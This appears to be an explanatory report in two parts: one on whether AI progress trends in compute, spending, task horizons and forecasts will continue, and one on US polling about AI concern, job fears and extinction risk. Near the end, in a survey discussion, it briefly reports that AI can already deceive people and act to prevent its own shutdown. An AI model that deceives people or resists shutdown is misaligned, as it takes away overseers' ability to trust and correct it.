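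Harper's claim is about what a language model is, so an upward trend in performance can't refute it. But commentators have often inferred from such claims that models will fail at particular kinds of work, and those predictions have often been wrong. A program trained to predict words has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Still, some failings last longer than others. In METR's November tests, even the newest models couldn't design a useful AI evaluation.

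### The Covid-19 analogy

*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a blog post, credits the philosopher Will MacAskill with a similar analogy. The blogger recalls that when the virus had infected only about 300 people outside China, the media reported that it was too soon for alarm, while people who looked at the growth rate rather than the low count correctly expected millions of infections.

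The Covid-19 analogy is a good reply to people who judge AI's future from its present level, but it's much weaker as evidence that AI's growth will last. Epidemiologists know that cases grow exponentially because each infected person infects several others. In early 2020 they also knew the ceiling, since almost everyone could still catch the virus, which left room for about 25 doublings from 300 cases. Nobody knows of a comparable mechanism that makes AI's abilities double, or where their ceiling is. The blogger concedes that the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI than it was for Covid-19.

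People are also more likely to remember the epidemic that kept growing than the ones that didn't. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention calculated that Ebola could infect up to 1.4 million people in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the following January if nothing changed. Governments, aid workers and residents made major changes, and the whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 recorded cases.

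Small differences in a growth rate matter too. The blogger says the length of task AI can do doubles every seven months, then rounds this to two doublings a year. Two doublings a year would lengthen the tasks about a millionfold in a decade, while doubling every seven months would lengthen them about 145,000-fold. The blogger adds that progress would still be explosive if the trends slowed by a factor of five. That's plausible for the number of AI models that companies can run, which the blogger says grows 25-fold each year. If that growth took five years instead, the number would still nearly double annually. But task length would grow only about elevenfold in ten years.

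### Will the causes of AI progress last?

A trend line doesn't explain why the trend should continue. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes much of AI's recent progress to resources that had built up before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could adapt the designs for AI. Vast amounts of text were available for training, and most office work already happened on computers. AI companies could draw on these resources very quickly, but only once.

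Some of the ways companies increase training compute also have natural limits. In *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, Heffernan cites a breakdown by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Each year since 2018, the developers of leading models have used about 1.7 times as many chips, trained for 1.5 times as long and had chips 1.4 times as fast. If a three-month training run lengthened by half every year, it would take nearly two years by the fifth year, and rivals would release several newer models before it finished. If runs stopped getting longer, the other two factors would still multiply training compute by about 2.4 a year, rather than 3.6.

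Extrapolators reply that new causes replace old ones, as when chipmakers kept Moore's law going with one manufacturing technique after another. AI's own contribution to research could be the next cause. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck in ideas, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But Zvi quotes METR as saying that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and that it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining the speed-up would help others go faster.

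Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but companies also spend on experiments, staff and data, so both accounts could be partly right. If spending matters most, the acceleration will last only as long as investors keep paying for it.

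### Could money, chips or power run short?

The table shows how fast the main inputs are growing. The chip figures come from Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Heffernan, Josh You) and *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li). The money figures come from Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

| Quantity | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
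|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | about 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Capacity of all AI chips sold so far to run agents | 4.6 times | 5 to 6 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | about 1.5 times | 21 months |
| Computing power per unit of electricity | about 1.3 times | 28 months |
| Capital spending by five large technology companies | 2.2 times | 11 months |
| Revenue from AI | 4.2 times | 6 months |

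The growth in spending can't last. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and their capital spending over the first nine months equalled 2.3% of US GDP. If that share doubled every year, it would exceed a third of GDP in 2030. All but Microsoft already invest more than their operations bring in, so they need lenders and shareholders to cover the difference. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round but raised $11 billion. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues point out in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the railway, electricity and internet booms all led to downturns before people saw the full benefits.

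But AI revenue is growing faster than spending, though from a lower level, and chips keep getting better. Even if spending stayed flat, the computing power it bought would double about every 21 months. A shortage of money would probably slow the growth of computing power rather than end it.

Chip supply is already growing more slowly than in 2023. The capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power, largely because Nvidia's newest chips are well suited to that work, but Epoch expects this growth to slow too. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the estimate, moving from Nvidia's H200 chip to its GB300 multiplied the capacity per chip by eight, while the next step should multiply it by only about 2.2. These capacities are calculated, and when Epoch checked one model, the GB300's real output was around half the calculated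 figure.

Demand seems to be growing faster still. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, is outpacing supply. In April, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reported that the price of renting Nvidia's chips had risen by about 48% in recent months. The shortage is evidence both that customers want AI, as extrapolators can argue, and that supply is already a limit, as sceptics can argue.

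Electricity is the slowest input to expand. The leading AI supercomputers have become about 2.5 times as fast each year but only 1.34 times as energy-efficient, so each year's leader needs nearly twice as much electricity as the last. Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School said in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* that the world has enough energy overall but lacks reliable capacity where and when data centres need it.

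### Is the growth logistic?

Exponential growth in the real world always ends eventually, so commentators disagree about when it will end for AI and how capable AI will be by then. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares the years after ChatGPT's launch to a beach where the sea has suddenly drawn back while most people carry on as normal. As its example of "exponential blindness", the essay cites a preprint in which University of Pennsylvania researchers argued that METR's curve was an S-curve about to level off. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the preprint appeared, and the essay treats these models as an effective refutation.

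Two new models aren't enough to rule out an S-curve, especially when METR's estimates for the latest models were so uncertain. But METR still found exponential progress on checkable tasks in November, so the plateau didn't come when the preprint predicted.

Extrapolators often say that a trend which has lasted for years deserves the benefit of the doubt. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule in 1993 that puts a rough number on this. If something has lasted $n$ years and you happen to observe it at a random point in its life, the chance that it lasts at least $t$ more years is

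$$\frac{n}{n+t}$$

METR's trend goes back about seven years, so the rule gives it a 70% chance of lasting another three and a 50% chance of lasting another seven. However, the rule assumes that we observe the trend at a random moment, and people pay most attention to trends when they look most impressive. It also leaves out everything known about chips and money. It's still a useful check on anyone who is nearly certain that the trend will continue or that it's about to stop.

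AI's abilities have no limit as obvious as the one on a company's revenue. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, cites a calculation by the podcaster Rob Wiblin that Anthropic's revenue would equal world GDP in early 2028 if it kept growing at its recent rate. Growth had to slow well before then, and it did in the third quarter.

### Do the charts measure what matters?

Soon after METR published its first chart, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected to readers who took the chart as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years. Test scores had misled people before. By 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

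Naam gives the most detailed version of this objection. He calculates that, at 80% success, the task lengths estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times those of the real research tasks that AI handles at OpenAI, and 41 times those at Google.

An extrapolator can reply that exponential growth soon makes up for a constant gap. If tasks in tests are $k$ times as long as those in real work, and both lengths double every $T$ days, real work lags behind the tests by

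$$T \log_2 k$$

With a doubling time of 131 days, a 33-fold gap means a lag of about 660 days, or 22 months. On this view, by about September 2028 AI would do in real offices what the charts show today.

But the reply works only if the gap stays constant, and Naam finds that it is widening. If real tasks lengthen more slowly than test tasks, the lag grows every year. Naam's evidence is a few months of data from one company, which is too little to establish a long-run growth rate. Several years of such figures from every large AI developer would be valuable.

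### "The missing quadrant"

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts people in the debate along two axes, how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable AI and its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who hope to keep society safe mainly by slowing AI's improvement. People who take only the obstacles seriously tend to defend existing professions and rules. The three researchers take both seriously and think too few others do.

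They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but expect human and organisational change to determine how fast its effects arrive. They therefore extrapolate from past capabilities to future ones, but reject extrapolating from capabilities to social change. They qualify even the first extrapolation because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

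Kapoor and his colleagues use medicine as their main example. If finding a promising drug takes three years and testing it on patients takes seven (these numbers are made up), an AI that found drugs instantly would only cut the total from ten years to seven. Discussion often ends there, but they think it should also cover whether regulators and researchers could safely speed up the testing.

This view relies on extrapolation too. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, predicted that AI's transformative effects would take decades, partly because earlier technologies spread slowly. Their opponents think a superintelligent AI could remove the obstacles to adoption itself. It could perhaps design better trials or run a company with no old habits to unlearn, but it would still take time to see whether a drug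 worked in patients.

Evidence on adoption is mixed. Understanding AI reports that 45% of 85,000 sampled customers of Ramp, a payments company, pay for Anthropic's services. That share has barely grown since July, and OpenAI's has been flat since mid-2025. But Anthropic's customers from the third quarter of 2025 together spent about ten times as much a year later. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. If economic growth jumped within a year or two of a leap in AI's abilities, Kapoor and his colleagues would have to reconsider their view.

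### What experts disagree about

Most experts don't forecast such a jump. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Participants then forecast the US economy, both overall and assuming each scenario came true.

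Economists on average gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance, including 14% for rapid progress. But the median forecast for annual GDP growth to 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5% in every group, close to the recent rate. Even assuming rapid progress, the median economist forecast 3.3% and the median AI specialist 3.7%, rising to 3.5% and 5.3% for the late 2040s. Economists most often explained their caution by pointing to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. Anthropic's model later derived 5.4% growth for 2030 from the public's answers about AI, more than double the public's direct forecast.

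Karger and colleagues then asked why economists' forecasts differ. They used variance, a standard measure of spread, and split it into four parts. For growth to 2030, the shares were:

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
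| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Economists disagreed far more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable it would become. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, and Zvi also thinks sincere disagreements about AI are usually about its future capabilities.

A relatively sceptical economist gave rapid AI progress a chance of about 7%, and a relatively confident one gave it 20%. The typical economist expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so this disagreement changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. Economists differed much more in their growth forecasts even when they all assumed rapid progress, and the middle half of those forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

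The same calculation could give the opposite result among people who expect rapid AI to bring growth of 15% or more, since they would care a great deal about how likely rapid AI was. Only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, and those with extreme views may be missing. Two people who assumed "rapid" progress could also have pictured very different machines, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may have been about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it had little effect, because participants' written explanations described broadly similar technology.

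A separate result supports them. LEAP's panelists, surveyed in February 2026, gave higher probabilities to rapid progress, but their economic forecasts were hardly different.

### Single events as turning points

Many people judge trends by the latest big event. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many users were disappointed. Within a week, the New Yorker had published an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport called *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*

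On METR's chart, GPT-5 was close to the long-run trend. METR's first estimate of its 50% horizon was about one and a half times that of o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. That rise matches a doubling time of around 190 days. People who compared GPT-5 with o3 saw a small improvement because so little time had passed. By Lee's figure for GPT-4, GPT-5's horizon was more than thirty times as long as GPT-4's.

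The disappointment persuaded some people that AI is a normal technology, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told them that they might have misunderstood the view. Their argument is about the long chain of steps between a capability and its effects, so it doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down.

The mood soon changed again. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy thought AGI was still a decade away. By December, according to Twyman, he was writing that coding agents had transformed his profession. These views are compatible, since an agent can be extremely useful to programmers and still be far from matching people at everything. Wiblin, however, had concluded that AI was in a slump, and he changed his mind after programmers took to Claude Opus 4.5.

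The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 had the opposite effect to GPT-5. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, suggests that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. Williams is still sceptical that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years, but thinks the best arguments against that prediction dispute its speed and scale rather than its direction. The disagreement about speed still matters, because a government would prepare very differently for a change that took five years than for one that took fifty.

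A proof can also arrive suddenly when ability is improving steadily. If an AI has a chance $p$ of finding a proof on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If an AI makes 1,000 attempts at a proof, increasing the chance $p$ that each attempt succeeds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 raises the chance of finding a proof from about 10% to 63%. One success is enough because a computer can throw out the failures. But an AI that handles a company's refunds has to get nearly every case right the first time.

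The proof is strong evidence against the idea that AI levelled off in 2025, but weaker evidence that it is improving at open-ended work. Suppose someone who thinks AI is improving at everything would have given it a 30% chance of proving the hypothesis this year, and someone who thinks it is improving mainly at checkable tasks would have given it 25%. The proof then favours the first view by only 6 to 5. If expert reviewers accepted research papers written by AI agents, that would be much better evidence for the first view.

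## How worried is the public about AI, and about which risks?

About half of US adults feel more concerned than excited about AI, and that share has hardly changed since 2023. The share who fear any particular disaster is much harder to estimate. In polls since the summer of 2025, between 27% and 73% of Americans have given some sign of fearing that AI could wipe out humanity, and most of that range probably comes from differences in the questions.

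### Concern jumped in 2023 and then levelled off

Pew Research Center regularly asks US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its report *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results up to June 2026, when 3,488 people answered.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
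|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The small changes since 2023 could easily be due to chance, but the 14-point jump between 2022 and 2023, which took less than eight months, is too large for that. A change of wording can't explain the jump either, because Pew Research Center (2026) used the same question in both years. Only the 2021 question was different. It was longer and described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks.

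OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December 2022 survey. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. By August, many people who had never thought about AI had tried a chatbot or heard a warning about one. This exposure is the most likely reason for the jump, although Pew didn't ask people why they had changed their minds.

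It's harder to explain why concern then stayed level for three years while AI's measured abilities grew enormously.

Part of the answer may be that Pew asks only which feeling is stronger, so someone who was slightly uneasy in 2023 and is terrified now gives the same answer both times. Answers to questions about harm have changed more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026 in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points since April 2025. (Gallup's figures are lower because it lets people answer "equal amounts", and 52% did.) But Gallup's figure is only back to about where it was in 2023,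 so it doesn't show worry rising in step with AI's abilities.

People may also have noticed only some of the improvement. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who think AI drives worse than people fell by just seven points, and the share who think it gives worse medical advice fell by five. In 2026, Gallup's respondents still rated AI below people at every task Gallup had asked about in both years. But people can't have missed the change entirely, because a slight majority in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

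Although the total stayed level, it combines large increases in some age groups with large decreases in others. The table shows the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

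Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Each age group is a small part of the sample, so any single figure is imprecise, but the older group's concern fell in three surveys in a row. Both groups reacted to AI progress, in opposite ways, even though the public as a whole seemed to stop reacting.

#### Young adults and jobs

Jobs are a plausible reason for young adults' growing concern, since many are just starting their careers. The share of under-30s who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Gallup found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to create more jobs than it removes fell from 14% to 5% in one year.

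In Pew's survey, 71% of adults now expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024, while the share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%. Gallup found that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years. Gallup's figure may be higher, despite the shorter period, because Pew lets people say they aren't sure, and 14% did.

### Which risks do people fear most?

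In June, Anthropic (2026) published the first results of the Anthropic Public Record, a survey series. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents picked the harms that concerned them personally from a list of 20 possible harms from AI and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried".

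The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a more recent poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos. The pollsters asked 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October 2026 how high they thought various risks were, although only half the sample answered some of the questions.

| Risk | At least somewhat worried (Anthropic) | See a "high risk" (ABC, Post and Ipsos) |
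|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | – | 73% |
| Job losses | 64% | 65% |
| People can't think or decide without AI | 56% | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | – | 54% |
| Misinformation | 52% | – |
| AI "going rogue" | between 25% and 50% | – |
| Human extinction | – | 33% |

Job loss ranks above dependence on AI in both polls, and fears about machines acting against people rank lower. Anthropic's respondents worried more often about AI surveillance and about criminals and terrorists using AI than about AI going rogue. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

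The figures for job loss are nearly identical but measure different things. Anthropic's survey counted people who were only mildly worried, whereas the October poll counted only those who called the risk high. Americans may have become more alarmed in the eleven months between the polls. But people can also think that AI will put many others out of work without worrying much about themselves. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 48.6% thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% thought so for themselves.

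In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who use AI every day at work were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who don't use AI at all. Experience may reassure people, or people who like AI may use it more. Americans with postgraduate degrees were almost 10 percentage points more likely to be worried about their jobs than those with a high-school education or less. Anthropic notes that educated workers' tasks overlap more with what people now ask AI to do.

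People who worry about becoming dependent on AI seem to be thinking mostly about the future, or about other people. About a fifth of them said that losing AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their own lives, compared with about a third of those who didn't have this worry.

### How the form of a question changes the answer

Pollsters can ask people to choose the worst risk from a list, rate each risk separately, or estimate how likely a disaster is by a given date. These methods produce very different percentages from the same beliefs. Rethink Priorities, a research group that also studies risks from AI, polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023 and compared the results with a YouGov poll from around the same time.

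| Answer | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the likeliest cause of human extinction | 4% | Rethink Priorities |
| Extinction from AI within 10 years is at least moderately likely | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| Extinction from AI within 50 years is at least moderately likely | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
| I worry at least a fair amount about AI's negative effects in daily life | 28% | Rethink Priorities |
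| Extinction from AI is at least somewhat likely, with no date given | 44% | YouGov |
| I am at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race | 46% | YouGov |

Nearly half of Americans feared extinction from AI that spring, and 4% thought it the main danger. These findings are consistent, because someone might see a 10% chance that AI would eventually kill everyone and a 20% chance that nuclear war would do so. That person could be very concerned about AI, call extinction from AI unlikely, and not choose AI when asked for the most likely cause. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 42% chose nuclear war.

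In Anthropic's survey, 64% of people worried about job loss and 48% chose curing diseases as a hope, but Anthropic warns that these figures don't show that fear of unemployment is more common than hope for a cure. People rated every worry, so they could worry about all of them. They could choose only three hopes from a list of 17, so the percentage for each hope depends on the other items listed and the three-choice limit. If everyone had chosen at random, each hope would have received about 18%.

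How a poll describes AI also affects the answers. Monmouth University's poll in early 2023 described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and just 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. A Rethink Priorities poll a few months later found 48%, but it also offered a wider range of answers between good and bad, so the description may explain only part of the difference.

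Pollsters can get different results from nearly the same question. Monmouth and Rethink Priorities both asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% agreed in Monmouth's poll, compared with 70% in Rethink Priorities'. A difference of 10 or 15 points between polls by different organisations is therefore weak evidence that opinion has changed.

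### How many people expect extinction or loss of control?

Several more recent polls have asked Americans about extinction. Quartz's *Most Americans worry AI will displace workers, poll finds* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News/YouGov poll of 1,770. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 adults that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico.

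| What respondents said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac, September 2026 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | Politico, September 2026 |
| AI could risk the future of humankind | 58% | Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity | 53% | Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 |
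| High risk of human extinction | 33% | ABC, Post and Ipsos, October 2026 |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | The Argument, May–June 2026 |

The highest figures include people with mild or moderate fears. About half of Quinnipiac's 73% (38% of respondents) were "very concerned". Politico's 63% combines the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. Without the moderate answers, the share falls to 37%, close to the 33% who told ABC the risk was high. So around a third of Americans seem to regard extinction as a serious danger, and perhaps another third are uneasy about the possibility.

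The 53% in Yahoo's poll doesn't fit this well, since it is about twice the 27% The Argument found with a similar question. The Argument polled registered voters rather than all adults, and "destroy humanity" may suggest something less final than extinction, but neither difference obviously explains a 26-point gap.

Headlines often make poll answers sound firmer than they were. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day". People who saw a moderate risk would agree with that statement, but so might many of the 15% who saw a very small risk and weren't included in the 63%.

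In the Yahoo poll, 63% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to become so advanced that people could no longer control it, while 53% expected it to destroy humanity. These answers are consistent, because an uncontrollable AI might not be hostile or might do only limited damage.

#### The Future of Life Institute's survey

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, found that 66% said the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could easily agree, since even a small chance of killing everyone is a reason for caution, so the 66% isn't a measure of how many people expect extinction. Perhaps more surprisingly, 23% called it a bad reason.

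Before answering, respondents read a description of AI that "significantly" exceeds the best human performance at almost every mental task. They also read that many AI researchers believe such systems could arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI, that critics warn of "extreme risks", and that supporters expect enormous benefits. The survey therefore measured the opinions of people who had just read an account that few Americans would have come across in quite that form.

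Respondents also reacted to the six risks in almost the same way. Between 61% and 66% called each a good reason not to build superhuman AI, whether the risk was extinction or a change in human values. Most also agreed with reasons to build it, and 67% called solving major scientific problems a good reason. Many people were evidently responding to whether something sounded good or bad, and hadn't weighed the reasons against one another.

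Bryson Gillette reports that people who know more about AI worry more. Among roughly the quarter of respondents who scored highest on a quiz about AI's current abilities, 79% called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who sees AI as dangerous would be more likely to guess those answers correctly, so the score partly measures worry.

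To judge how high a figure will be, the exact question is a better guide than the sponsor. Sponsors do decide what to ask and what to publish, and the sponsor here wants to stop the development of superintelligence. But Rethink Priorities also takes the risk of extinction seriously, and its 2023 poll produced some of the lowest figures. Anthropic, which sells AI, published the finding that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

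### Agreeing with a worry and acting on it

In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. On these rounded figures, voters who expected extinction were barely more likely than everyone else to rank AI as a top issue (about 7% compared with about 5%).

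Jain thinks the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change very quickly. Some voters may also feel powerless. A 58-year-old truck driver told the Associated Press that he couldn't do anything to control AI, then added, "It's going to evolve." Others may have no settled view. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that polls on such an unfamiliar subject may collect "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot when asked.

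Its own results partly support Jain's explanation. People who expected AI to do more harm than good worried about it far more in daily life than others did. That expectation predicted worry better than a belief in extinction, which is harder to picture than losing a job.

The same public can look much more engaged when people rate how important an issue is. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Respondents didn't have to choose between these two goals or rank AI against other concerns, such as food prices.

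Fear of extinction also doesn't stop people from using or liking AI. In the Yahoo poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

### Did the warnings of September 2026 change opinion?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to SmarterArticles, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic said days later that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years, and newspapers and broadcasters around the world covered the statement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for AI development to slow down.

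Warnings that AI could cause human extinction were a huge news story but apparently did little to change people's general attitude to AI. The best test is a question that the same pollster had asked before the warnings, because the questions pollsters rushed to ask about extinction have no earlier results for comparison. In March, Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. In the October AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, almost the same as Pew's 63% in February, although the two polls offered slightly different answer options.

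It may have had more effect on the specific fear. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, and its title suggests a rise in concern. YouGov also found many more liberals worrying about the end of humanity in September 2026 than in 2023, but their concern could have grown at any time in those three years.

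In the autumn polls, most Americans wanted AI companies to go more slowly, but the share who wanted them to stop depended on the options offered. When Politico offered a choice between pausing and continuing development, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters in a Bryson Gillette survey opposed companies building superintelligence. All of these polls came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

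### A gap between the parties

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity (42% and 45%). By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

Other polls from the autumn of 2026 show a similar partisan gap. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious.

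A year earlier, Eom and colleagues found almost no difference between the parties, with 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans calling AI very or extremely risky for society. The gap may have opened in 2026, perhaps because President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and opposed slowing AI down, and voters often follow their party's leaders. But Eom's question was about risk in general, and the parties still agree on several specific risks. Majorities of both told ABC there was a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and eliminating many jobs.

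The gap is also smaller in Politico's poll, which grouped people by their 2024 vote. Among people who voted for the right, 34% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or saw a significant risk that it would, compared with 43% on the left. On each side, 17% thought it almost certain.

Age differences depend on the question even more than party differences do. People over 65 were the most likely to tell Pew that they felt more concerned than excited. But in Eom's survey, the youngest adults were the most likely to call AI very risky for society (57.4% of those aged 18 to 25, compared with 44.1% of those over 65). In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of people over 40. Older people's answers to Pew probably have more to do with a lack of excitement than with greater concern, since only 4% of them were more excited than concerned.

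### The public and AI experts

Experts are far more enthusiastic about AI than the public, according to *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). The report draws on Pew surveys of 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October that year.

| View | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
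| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |

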